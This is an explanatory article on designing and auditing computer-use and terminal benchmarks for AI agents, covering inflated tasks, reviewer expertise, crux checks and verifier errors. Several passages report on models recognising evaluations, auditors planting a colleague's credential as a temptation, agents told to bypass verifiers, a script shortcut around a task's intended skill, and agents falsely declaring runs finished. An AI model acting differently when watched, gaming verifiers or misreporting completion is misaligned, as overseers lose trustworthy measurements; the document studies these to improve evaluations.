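One sign of an inflated task is an instruction that asks the agent to do many things or look at many files. Each extra requirement might be something the user doesn't need, and the verifier might check it incorrectly. Bercovich thinks the ideal task can be described in two paragraphs.

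A short request can still involve a lot of material. *OSWorld 2.0* deliberately spreads information across files, applications and earlier records instead of putting it all in the prompt. A reviewer of such a task has to examine the workspace as well as the request.

Bercovich also distrusts instructions that sound as if a language model wrote them. They are wordy and over-structured, and read as though the writer wanted to help the agent succeed. Few people would write a full page of precise requirements by hand, so when a task has one, a model has usually written it and nobody has checked the details. The instruction can then be clear but ask for the wrong thing, which makes the task artificially difficult despite the apparent help.

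A robotic tone is becoming a less useful sign of an inflated task as models get better at sounding casual. The conversational rewrite of the Odysseys tasks, for example, removes that tone but can leave every unnecessary step in place.

A more lasting sign is the lack of a real scenario behind the task. Bercovich wants the task to be work that somebody is paid to do and that a professional would recognise as their job. Most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks were problems that contributors had faced at work. People aren't paid to do consumer tasks such as choosing their own knee surgeon, so the equivalent there is a person who has had the problem. A reviewer can ask the task's author when they last needed it done and what they did with the result.

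The way an author responds to feedback can also be a warning sign. Bercovich describes authors who start with a weak idea and revise it until it satisfies every item on a reviewer's list, which produces "a bad artificial task". The problem gets worse when a model reviews the task and the author uses another model to answer the comments. Each revision may fix a real fault without anyone asking whether the task was worth doing. Bercovich is also suspicious when reviewers still find major problems after two or three rounds.

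The reference solution can reveal another kind of artificial difficulty, where the author has withheld a fact the agent needs. A fair solution to a diagnostic task runs commands to find the fault and then fixes it. If the reference solution goes straight to the fix, or decrypts a file with a key that appears nowhere in the task, the author may be relying on private knowledge. Bercovich asks authors for a complete path from the instructions to the answer, with as much detail as people in their field would expect.

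Finally, Bercovich objects to instructions that prescribe how to do the work. A task may require an edited file, but it should not require the agent to edit it in a particular program, except to prevent cheating. Many Odysseys requests tell the agent to start on Google and then visit a particular site. These steps are suspicious if the user couldn't tell from the result whether the agent had followed them. The rule should be looser for computer-use benchmarks, because their makers may want to test whether an agent can operate a particular interface.

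### Why reviewers need to know the work

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used to assign reviewers to tasks at random. The reviewers had built tasks themselves and were good at tidying instructions and metadata, but Bercovich came to see random assignment as a mistake because tidying can't fix a task based on a bad idea. Bercovich now wants every task to be reviewed by someone who has built a task before and could solve the one under review.

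Necessary and unnecessary complexity can look the same to an outsider, who can accept a contrived task because its specialised language seems professional, or object to something that everyone in the field takes for granted. When an author defends a detail as standard practice, Bercovich asks for an authoritative source.

Model judges make the second mistake too. One judge called an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was under three metres tall. Bercovich finds models very good at reviewing tasks in general, but still wants a person to examine the failures on hard tasks.

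Bercovich wants reviewers to have experience of building tasks as well, because expertise in the subject isn't enough. An accountant may see at once that no office would want a particular report, but may not anticipate all the valid ways an agent could produce a useful one, or how it could earn credit without doing the work.

This kind of review takes a lot of time. Some of the best Terminal-Bench tasks took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours combined. At forty hours per task, the 80 screened Odysseys tasks would have taken 3,200 hours, which explains much of the appeal of model judges.

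*LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of personalised consumer tasks, divides the review among several people. Another task writer, with relevant expertise if needed, checks each task for accuracy, realism and completeness. A trained reviewer then checks that it is fair and difficult enough, and a third person gives final approval. If the trained reviewer sends a task back for being too easy, its writer may pad it after the realism check, so the first reviewer should check it again.

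The case for expert reviewers rests on experience, since Bercovich doesn't compare how much padding experts and other reviewers catch. Expertise probably helps less with everyday tasks than with technical ones, because most people can see that a group shirt order has little to do with an evening dress. For the surgeon task, the most useful reviewer might be someone who has recently chosen a surgeon and knows how many profiles they read before booking an appointment.

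### Can a judge tell benchmark tasks from real requests?

Researchers also test realism instead of relying on opinions about it. They mix real requests with benchmark prompts, hide the labels, and see whether a person, a language model or a trained classifier can tell them apart. If none of them can, the benchmark prompts resemble the real ones at least in the features those judges notice.

The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC (also called AUROC). Suppose the judge gives each item a score $s$, with higher scores for items that look more like a test. If $B$ is a random benchmark item and $R$ is a random real one, then

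$$\text{AUC} = P(s(B) > s(R)) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s(B) = s(R)).$$

An AUC of 0.5 means the judge does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it scores every benchmark item higher than every real one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge gains no advantage by rating every item as likely to be a test.

Safety researchers have developed this test the furthest, because a model that recognises an evaluation may not behave as it would with real users. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the first dedicated benchmark for it came from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025). Nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from an evaluation or from real use. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

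Li and colleagues updated the test with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each judge model answered up to five yes-or-no questions per transcript and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The researchers chose the questions separately for each judge, because questions that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another. Across 12 judges, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model had the highest AUC. A benchmark that passes this test today may therefore fail it when a better judge appears.

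A task can look like a benchmark and still have a real purpose. On SWE-bench-mini, which uses bugs from real software projects, and GDPval, which uses tasks based on professional work, GPT-5.4 nearly always pointed to an evaluation when asked where the transcript came from (scores above 0.89), but almost never when asked about the motivation behind the request (0.00 to 0.05). It apparently classified the tasks as tests but still treated the work as having a practical purpose. The motivation question is therefore more useful for detecting inflation.

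Some of the other questions are close to what a reviewer of inflated tasks needs to know, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would cause anyone concrete harm. An error in the price of a lease could, but it's hard to see how swapping the seventh and eighth bagel shops in a ranking would.

Writing style can also distort the results. Li and colleagues had six models judge the realism of real coding sessions, each involving one of the same six models. Since every session was real, the model's identity should not have affected the scores, but it explained 11.25% of their variation, mostly because of writing style. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic.

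A test of benchmark requests would have a similar problem if one model had rewritten all the benchmark prompts and the real requests were in people's own words, because a judge could tell them apart by style alone. A fairer test would have the same model rewrite the real requests too. Any remaining difference would be more likely to come from the content.

### Judging transcripts in pairs

Some researchers show the judge a test transcript and a real one, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript, and 50% is chance level. If the judge chose between transcripts using the same scores used to calculate the AUC, the win rate would be 1 minus the AUC, so a win rate of 10% would correspond to an AUC of 0.9.

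Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this measure on safety audits in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In these audits, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the environment to see whether a target model misbehaves. They tried to make the audits more realistic by having the auditor draft several versions of each action and revise them after criticism from the target model, which then chose the one that looked most like real use. The table shows the win rates, with the target model also acting as the judge.

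| Target model | Ordinary audit | After refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The refinement helped every time, but the judges could still usually identify the audit. It also made the audits drift from what they were supposed to test, most of all with GPT-5.5. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the audit's specific goal into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Makers of computer-use benchmarks could have the same problem if they revised tasks until a judge accepted them, because a task can lose its intended difficulty as it becomes more natural.

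Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor model continue the conversation. A judge then compared the results with 30 other real sessions. The continuations had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.29 for audits written from scratch.

The original sessions scored only 0.43, so the continuations were almost as convincing. A discriminator test therefore needs real sessions for comparison. Without them, a reader might see the continuations' 0.42 as a shortfall from 0.5 and blame the auditor.

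The result is encouraging for benchmark makers who build on real work, but part of the resemblance is unsurprising because each continuation included the real conversation before the cut, and the auditor added at most three exchanges. The close comparison is also based on only ten source sessions.

### What the discriminator test misses

A convincing transcript can contain an invented situation. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent has to upload code, the system rejects its password or key, and a colleague's working one is in a nearby file. The auditor planted this temptation, yet the continuations scored about as well as the real sessions they came from. That is useful in a safety audit, but natural wording and a believable setting can also hide the fact that nobody had the goal in a task. A chatty request for a dress, shoes and group shirts might pass as real in the same way.

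Real requests can also look odd. In the same study, 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates came from differences between the source sessions, so some real sessions evidently looked much less real than others. People make strange requests, change their minds and combine errands for reasons they don't explain. If benchmark makers removed everything a judge found suspicious, the remaining tasks could be more conventional than real use.

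A high AUC doesn't show what the judge detected either. It may have been padding, but it may also have been tidy punctuation, fictional company names or too many tasks about travel. Researchers can check whether a benchmark has the right mix of tasks by comparing it with logs of real use, but whether any one task is inflated is a separate question.

There is also little direct evidence for computer-use tasks. These studies judged whole transcripts, including the AI's replies, and mainly covered chats, coding and safety audits, so their results don't show how well a judge could distinguish an Odysseys request from a real one before an agent had responded. The method should still work on requests alone, but the judge would have less information.

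### Who would use each part?

Inflation occurs in particular parts of a task, so reviewers need to examine each part. They can compare the finished request with its seed, list everything the author added, and ask who would use each addition and for what. The answer should come from the original user or someone who has done this kind of work, not from a motive written into the request. If only the grader would use an addition, the benchmark's makers should try to get the evidence it provides from the agent's recorded actions instead.

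- For an extra source, would it change the user's decision, or would they have stopped looking by then?
- For a ranking, will anyone act on the places below the first few?
- For an open tab, will the user look at the page again, and would a link do just as well?
- For a document or spreadsheet, who will open it after the agent has finished?
- For a fixed number of items, does the number come from the user's situation or from the grader's need for something to count?
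- For a formatting or sorting rule, which person or program needs the output in that form?
- For an additional errand, would the user have put it in the same request, and would they notice if it were missing?

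## Do agents fail at the part that was meant to be hard?

Reviewers can ask these questions while a task is still a draft. Once agents have attempted it, their trajectories show where each attempt went wrong. Benchmark makers can compare those failures with the task's crux, the part its author says makes it hard.

In Bercovich's Windows XP task, the part meant to be hard is building an installation disc that answers every prompt. If an agent's disc misses a prompt, its score of zero is evidence about the ability Bercovich meant to test. The agent also scores zero if the emulator crashes before the installation starts, but that score is evidence only about the emulator.

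A crux check starts before any agent runs. The task's author writes down the crux, the part meant to be hard, so that nobody can choose it later to fit the failures. After the runs, reviewers confirm that the task works and that the verifier was right to reject the failed attempts. They then look for the earliest mistake that made each attempt fail, and note whether it happened at the crux, somewhere else, or at a point they can't determine from the record.

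### Why a low pass rate is not enough

To pass, an agent has to reach the crux, get through it and finish the rest of the task. Let $r$ be the share of attempts that reach the crux, $c$ the share of those that get through it, and $f$ the share of those that then finish correctly. The pass rate is

$$r \times c \times f.$$

Very different tasks can have the same pass rate, as these invented figures show.

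| Reach the crux | Get through it | Finish the rest | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 100% | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |

Only the task in the top row is hard for the stated reason. In the middle row, most agents never reach the hard part, perhaps because they can't log in. In the bottom row, most agents solve the hard part but fail for another reason, such as closing a tab they should have left open. With a pass rate of zero, it is also unclear whether anyone can pass.

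### The 125 Terminal-Bench tasks that no agent passed

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, which cover 1,081 contributor proposals, 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. Bercovich is a co-author, so the study is partly an audit by the benchmark's own reviewers.

About a quarter of the runs were controls. In 1,605 of them, the team ran the author's reference solution to see whether the verifier would accept it. In another 1,309, they submitted nothing, which the verifier should reject. In the other 4,668, they told an agent to pass by any available means, to see whether it could get around the verifier.

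Of the 639 tasks, 125 were not passed by any agent in an ordinary run. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ran a series of checks on each of these tasks, stopping at the first that applied.

| Check, in order | Label | Tasks | What the maintainers can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 | Repair the solution, the verifier or the task |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure failure | 8 | Fix the environment and run the task again |
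| There is strong evidence that agents can pass by bypassing the verifier | Passable only by a bypass | 4 | Exclude or redesign the task |
| The reference solution ran at least once and always passed | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 | Keep the task |
| None of the above | Uncertified | 21 | Collect more evidence |

The order affects the counts because a task with both a broken reference solution and an unreliable environment counts only toward the first category. The bypass check is deliberately strict and requires a saved file or other lasting trace that defeats the verifier, not just a suspicious score.

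A task can score zero because it is too hard for the agents or because the infrastructure failed. Agents attempted iron-codex 33 times without passing, and the median failed attempt used about 275,000 output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). Its reference solution passes, so it remains a candidate for a genuinely hard task. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

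The audit found a definite problem in 26 of the 125 tasks, or about a fifth. The 21 uncertified tasks may be sound, but none has a recorded pass by its reference solution. A broken reference solution doesn't prove that a task is impossible, since the mistake may be only in the solution.

Some of the 78 candidates are also less certain than others. The reference solution ran only once for 53 of them, so requiring two successful runs would have left only 25. Changing the infrastructure threshold affected only one to three tasks. Labels from a panel of automatic judges matched hand-assigned labels on 41 of 53 disputed runs, so some of the underlying evidence is debatable.

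Certifying a task does not check whether agents fail at its crux, the part that was meant to be hard. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say that a task can have a working solution while agents spend most of their time on setup and missing software packages. They found that some failures clearly occurred at the crux and others were dominated by setup, and they left cases unresolved when the record was unclear. The 78 certified tasks therefore appear to work, but agents may still have failed them for the wrong reason.

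### Pass rates of rejected tasks

The records also include 555 proposals that closed without entering the benchmark. A language model read each review thread and picked the main reason for rejection. The table gives the average pass rate for several of these reasons.

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Not difficult enough | 64% |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
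| Verifier that agents can trick | 41% |
| Broken or inconsistent from run to run | 18% |
| Ambiguous or missing information | 17% |
| Too hard, or verifier tied to one particular solution | 10% |

Pass rate identifies tasks that are too easy, but the average ambiguous or broken proposal would have met the 30% limit in the call for Terminal-Bench 3. A benchmark maker who selected tasks by pass rate alone would keep many such proposals.

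Agents struggled with about 42% of the 349 rejected proposals they attempted, with a pass rate of 20% or less on each. The recorded reasons for rejection are approximate because each proposal received only one, even if it had several faults, and the model read each thread only once.

### The cost of the cheapest success

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also looked for a measure of difficulty that still works when agents sometimes pass. For each of 346 tasks, they recorded the fewest output tokens used in any successful attempt. The median was 24,829 tokens for the 217 tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for the 129 that they passed more often. Using this token count to tell the two groups apart gave an AUC of 0.750, where 0.5 would be chance.

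Some of this difference may come from the measure, which takes the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. A task that agents rarely pass has fewer successes to choose from, so its minimum tends to be higher. Suppose that successful attempts at two tasks both use between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens, spread evenly over that range. The minimum will average 20,000 tokens for a task with one success and 12,000 for a task with nine.

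The authors warn that token use also depends on how wordy a model is, which tools it has and how often it retries. They call the result descriptive and don't treat it as a measure of intrinsic hardness. Token use is even less useful for detecting inflated difficulty, because padding uses tokens too. They propose an experiment with graded hints that could reveal more about the source of difficulty, but they have not run it.

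### What carries over to graphical tasks

Terminal-Bench tasks run on the command line, so the proportions in this audit may not hold for computer-use benchmarks. Environment failures are probably more common on live websites. Token counts are also harder to compare. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned nearly the same partial score, but Opus used about four times as many output tokens.

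The order of the checks does carry over. Before treating a zero as evidence that a graphical task is hard, evaluators can confirm that a known solution passes, that an untouched machine fails and that the websites were working. The known solution is harder to provide, because it may be a long series of clicks rather than a script. Abhyankar and colleagues provided one for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, but those tasks take a person only a few minutes each. For *OSWorld 2.0*, XLANG Lab relied on two annotators who completed each task.

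A stronger agent can partly replace a reference solution. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether low scores on two sets of web tasks came from a faulty setup. A stronger agent completed some tasks in both sets, so the setup can record a success, but the remaining tasks may still be impossible.

### Failures that were not failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 of the 23, the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected the result, and in the other seven the task was broken. Another five cases were unclear.

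| Benchmark | Failed attempts | Wrongly rejected | Broken task | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine, and another showed it a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but failed the task.

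Wrong rejections have the largest effect when scores are low. If an agent scores 20 out of 100 and this audit's overall rates apply to its 80 failures, about nine of those attempts were really successes and about four were on broken tasks. Counting the nine as passes and excluding the four would raise the score to about 30%. The true correction could be smaller, because Dong and colleagues looked only at failures and could not count attempts that had wrongly passed.

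The 15.3% is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the judges often disagreed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet labelled every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every attempt on which the models disagreed. On those 104, Claude Sonnet judged the lowest share of verdicts wrong, at 7.7%, and one of the human groups judged the highest, at 20.2%.

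Newer evidence also suggests that wrong verdicts are common on OSWorld. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a verifier that investigates the result as an agent would. The verifier's verdict differed from OSWorld's official label on 57 recorded attempts, and an adjudicator who saw neither verdict agreed with the verifier on 37 of them.

On longer tasks, faults of this kind can be harder to separate from an agent's mistakes. XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 annotate the runs of four models on *OSWorld 2.0*, and people then checked the annotations. For 31% to 43% of each model's runs, the annotations list a possible mismatch between what happened on the screen and what the environment or the scoring recorded. A run could have several problems, and the mismatch only had to be a plausible contributor, so listing one is much weaker than finding that the verdict was wrong.

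Researchers who want to know why agents fail should therefore remove doubtful failures first. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching the web, started with 1,674 answers that a model had marked as wrong. Before diagnosing any failures, expert annotators discarded 431 cases because the answer was acceptable, the question was faulty, the record was incomplete, or the case depended on evidence that the record didn't contain.

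Dong and colleagues diagnosed the 122 failures they considered genuine. The most common problem, with 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. Planning errors accounted for 35% of the failures, compared with 14% for errors such as clicking on the wrong thing.

These diagnoses are less reliable than the verdicts. The two models agreed with a kappa of 0.71 on whether an attempt had really failed, but only 0.41 on why. A crux check depends on such diagnoses. It also needs screenshots, since GPT-5.5 found 14 wrongly rejected attempts with them but only 8 without them.

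### Handled, Blocked and Untested

XLANG Lab came closest to a crux check for long computer-use tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the challenges with which the lab tags each task serve as stated cruxes. The lab gave the attempts of three models one of these labels for each tagged challenge:

- **Handled:** the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it.
- **Blocked:** the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
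- **Untested:** the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut around it.

In the student visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 saw that a certificate for $12,000 was not enough, asked the user for a new one, checked it and submitted the application. XLANG Lab labelled the challenge Handled, although the agent lost points because the evaluator compared values incorrectly.

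GPT-5.5 was Blocked on a task that required it to follow a video tutorial about slide animation. It identified the right techniques but inserted ready-made images instead of the editable objects the tutorial called for.

The Untested label can apply to successes too. GPT-5.5 reached the required score in Chrome's dinosaur game by running a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The task was meant to test whether an agent can react to a moving screen using screenshots, so this success is not evidence that GPT-5.5 can. Only six tasks have the tag for moving screens, so one shortcut changes the success rate for that challenge by 17 percentage points.

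XLANG Lab concludes from the labels that agents are weakest at recovering and keeping track of information that the instruction doesn't give them. The lab also says that agents score lowest on these challenges, but its raw scores don't support that. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50% on tasks that require it to infer unstated information, higher than its 43% on tasks that involve following a tutorial. The conclusion from the labels may still be right, because an agent can fail a task with a tutorial for reasons unrelated to the tutorial.

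Benchmark makers can also take steps in advance to reduce the number of attempts that never reach the intended difficulty. *EnvOS* (2026) tests whether agents notice when information changes during a task. In its basic design, the change happens only after the agent has seen the old value, so an agent cannot avoid the problem by arriving late. If an attempt at the clinic booking workflow never triggers the change, the researchers replace that attempt instead of counting it as a failure.

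### Tasks that are easy for people

XLANG Lab also compared how hard tasks are for people and for agents. It rated a task easy for people if a skilled person needs less than half an hour, and hard if they need more than two hours. It rated a task hard for agents if the average partial score of five models was below 30%.

| Difficulty for people | Share that is hard for agents |
| --- | --- |
| Hard | 76.3% |
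| Medium | 57.4% |
| Easy | 44.4% |

Agents tend to struggle more with tasks that take people longer, but they also struggle with many quick ones. XLANG Lab attributes the difficulty of quick tasks to demands that people manage without effort, such as checking an edited video. The evidence on quick tasks is limited, however. The percentages are consistent with a group of only nine quick tasks, four of which were hard for agents.

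The label also depends on which models are in the average. If the two weakest score zero on a task, the other three must average at least 50% to keep it out of the hard group.

A task that is easy for people and hard for agents deserves a closer look, because the comparison alone doesn't show why the agents fail. They may lack an ability that people take for granted, or the verifier may reject correct work.

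### Intended and realised difficulty

Finding the cause of a failure is easier when a task has only one demanding part. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 small web tasks, each testing a single component such as a slider, a date picker or a table. People needed an average of 2.7 actions and less than five seconds per task.

A language model wrote the tasks and rated their intended difficulty in seven respects, including how much precision they require and how many similar objects the agent has to tell apart. In one task, the agent must filter a table of invoices that sits between two similar-looking tables. The task is meant to be hard mainly because the agent has to pick the right table.

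The finished page may be easier or harder than its author intended, so Guan and colleagues also measured its realised difficulty. A program replays a person's recorded clicks and measures 24 features along the way, such as the size of the targets, the space between them and the number of menu layers. The program needs the recording because some menus appear only after a click.

The intended difficulty ratings were right on average. Agents passed 87% of tasks in the easiest of four tiers and 65% in the hardest. The ratings for individual sources of difficulty were much less informative. Required precision had a correlation of 0.44 with the failure rate, which explains about a fifth of the variation between tasks. The need to tell similar objects apart had a correlation of only 0.09. A task's author can therefore be wrong about what makes it hard, so the stated source of difficulty needs to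 be checked against real attempts.

Two failures by GPT-5.4 mini show what such a check can find. In one task, the agent had to drag a meter to 42%. It found the right meter and dragged it, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, and the agent ran out of steps with the meter at about 28%. It failed at the crux, precise dragging. In another task, it had to reorder cards on a board to match a picture. It misread the picture, decided the cards were already in order and never dragged anything, so the attempt didn't test its dragging.

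Guan and colleagues classified 8,864 failed attempts in this way. Errors in setting a continuous value, as with the meter, made up 20%, and failures to carry out a drag made up 4%. More than half of all failed attempts ended with the agent repeating itself, but this happened with every type of error. The repetition that Dong and colleagues found so often may therefore partly result from earlier problems.

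The classification is biased towards the conclusion that agents fail at the intended difficulty, which matters for crux checks. The program started with the problem that each component was expected to cause and changed the label only when the record indicated a different problem. When a separate model reviewed 20 selected cases and tried to refute the diagnosis, it changed the diagnosis in five.

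### Locating the failure with subgoals

An agent can fail at many points in a longer task. Tasks in NVIDIA's *OSWorld-Pro* have nine subgoals on average, which the agent must complete in order. People labelled every step in a set of recorded attempts with the subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

Agents completed about 65% of the subgoals in those attempts and never attempted another 23%, about two-thirds of those they left unfinished. If the part of a task that was meant to be hard comes late, many failed attempts may contain no evidence about it because the agents never reached it. A low completion rate for the last subgoal may only mean that few agents got that far.

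Subgoals also show how much of a task an agent completed before failing. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of feasible subgoals but only 75% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed a similar share of tasks (76%) but fewer subgoals (86%), so its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks or happened earlier in them.

The language model that grades new attempts matched human judgements of whether a subgoal was complete in 94% of cases, nearly as often as a second person did. But it was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals. People judged that 15% of steps were aimed at something impossible, while the model at its highest effort flagged only 5%. The NVIDIA team therefore used the human judgements to exclude impossible subgoals from the scores. Without those judgements, a benchmark could easily count faults in the environment as agent failures.

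The list of subgoals does not by itself show whether agents fail at the part that was meant to be hard, because it gives demanding and trivial subgoals the same weight. Someone still has to identify which subgoal was meant to be hard.

### A sound task with an unnecessary slide

One published OSWorld-Pro task is to prepare a quarterly business review. The agent must create a spreadsheet with a chart, a written report with a table of contents, and a presentation. The presentation must have at least five slides, including a title page, an agenda, a financial overview and recommendations.

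Those are only four slides, so the twelfth of the task's 13 subgoals is to add at least one more "to satisfy the minimum five-slide requirement". The request doesn't say what this slide should contain or give a reason for it, such as a manager's five-slide template.

The task nevertheless follows all the rules that the NVIDIA team set for its annotators, which required an explicit and precise goal, subgoals that all contributed to it, and a logical order for those subgoals. It should also pass the checks from the Terminal-Bench audit. A reference solution would work because a person can add a slide, an empty folder would fail, and a verifier can reliably count to five.

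An agent that produces everything else but stops at four slides misses one subgoal, so it fails the task under OSWorld-Pro's main score. That score is correct because the agent didn't follow the instruction, but the user stated no need for more than four slides beyond the instruction itself.

A crux check compares an agent's failures with what the task's author meant to be hard. It would catch this failure, because the task belongs to a group that tests whether agents can cope with different versions of Linux, and forgetting a slide is unrelated to that. But if the author had named "meeting every requirement of a long brief" as the crux, the missing slide would count as a failure at the intended point. The check therefore cannot show that a user needed the hard part.

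## Which changes to a task reveal where its difficulty comes from?

In a controlled test, researchers change one thing about a task, keep the model, tools, starting files and step budget the same, and measure how the score changes. For example, if the NVIDIA team deleted the five-slide minimum from its business review task and ran the same agents again, the change in their pass rate would show how much difficulty that requirement adds.

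### Removing one part at a time

The most direct test is to delete one source, ranking or deliverable from the request, along with the matching rubric items, and run the agent several times on both versions.

In the inflated bagel request from earlier, the agent must rank ten shops, leave ten menus open in tabs and write a memo explaining the ranking. The results below are invented.

| Version | Runs passed in full | Two-sided p against the full task |
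| --- | --- | --- |
| Full task | 2 of 10 | |
| Without the ranking | 4 of 10 | about 0.6 |
| Without the evidence tabs | 8 of 10 | about 0.02 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers of runs. The full task and the version without tabs have ten passes in 20 runs between them. If the tabs made no difference, any ten of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the passes. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 2 and 8, in either direction, would then be

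$$\frac{2\left[\binom{10}{0}\binom{10}{10}+\binom{10}{1}\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{2}\binom{10}{8}\right]}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{4252}{184756} \approx 0.02.$$

The tabs therefore probably do make the task harder. The result for the ranking is inconclusive, because a gap of two passes would often arise by chance. If the true pass rates were 20% and 40%, the tester would need about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $2.50 per run, which is what 100 turns of Opus cost on Odysseys, those 180 runs would cost $450 for one part of one task. Testers who try many parts also need a stricter threshold, since some differences will look significant by chance. With five parts, a common correction requires a p-value below 0.01, and even the result for the tabs would not meet that threshold.

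The pass rate can also rise because the grader checks one less thing. To measure this effect, the tester can regrade the original ten runs without the tab requirement. If six of them now pass, four of the six extra passes come from the change in grading. The other two probably come from agents doing better on the rest of the task, perhaps because they no longer use turns on tabs.

Some parts are hard to remove without changing others. The memo explains the ranking, so a tester who deletes the ranking has to change the memo too. Removing one part at a time can also miss a part's effect. Suppose the agent has 100 turns and needs 130, of which the ranking and the memo take 20 each. Removing either one leaves 110 turns of work, so the agent still fails and neither part seems to matter. The tester could detect their effects by starting from the short version, which takes 90 turns, and adding each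 part separately, because either one raises the total to 110.

Even a large, well-measured effect shows only which part of a task makes it difficult, so the tester still has to judge whether users want that part. If XLANG Lab deleted the late email from its expense claim task, agents would probably pass more often, but a real employee whose agent ignored that email might not get paid. A part can also be useless without adding difficulty. The order of the seventh and eighth bagel shops doesn't help the user, even if the agent can rank them easily.

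Bercovich suggests a more drastic cut for near misses. If an agent gets 90 subgoals right and misses five, and those five are the hard ones, perhaps the task should consist of only those five. Running the shorter task would also help show where the difficulty comes from. If agents still fail it, the other 90 subgoals added little except length. If they pass, the difficulty came from having to do everything together, which the task's author may or may not have meant to test.

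### Published experiments that come close

Several teams have made controlled changes to computer-use tasks, but no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have deleted a ranking, source or deliverable from a request and measured the effect on agents.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which used 519 pairs of tasks built on seven self-hosted websites. Both tasks in a pair have the same instruction and the same test for success, but in one of them the website has an added obstacle, such as a decoy record, a temporary server error or a false "Saved" message. Every obstacle has to be one that a competent user could notice and work around.

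The obstacles lowered the pass rates of six browser agents by 22.9 percentage points on average. People attempted 140 of the tasks, and their pass rate fell by 10.0 points on the first attempt and 5.7 on the second. The human results serve as a control because they show that most of the obstacles can be overcome. In about three quarters of their failures, the agents declared the run finished although a required change was missing.

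Yin and colleagues also report that each agent failed nearly half of the tasks it had solved without the obstacle. That figure probably overstates the effect, since an agent might also fail some of those tasks if it retried them on the unmodified site. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a few tasks only when the obstacle was present, which suggests some randomness between runs. The drop in the overall pass rate is more reliable because chance gains and losses tend to cancel out. The experiment is strong evidence that small changes to a website can make a task harder, but it doesn't show how often users see a false "Saved" message.

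Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, added parts to existing tasks instead of removing them. For web tasks, they combined independent tasks from WebArena into longer ones. The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet collapsed after very few additions. Chaining easy subtasks in AgentSynth had a similar effect. Some decline would be expected simply because the chance of failure compounds with each added task. The experiment shows that combining tasks lowers success rates, but it wasn't designed to find which added part lowered them most.

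Other teams have built suitable task variants but haven't run the comparison. *WebPageBench* (2026) has 82 variants that each change exactly one control on a page, such as a date picker, while the request stays the same. Its published results don't separate the variants from the originals, so they don't show how much each control matters. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) describes variants that get harder only by adding data and lookalike records, not steps. The hardest level has 12 to 20 confusing records, including some with one field slightly wrong. But the amount of relevant data also grows, so a lower score wouldn't show which of the two caused it.

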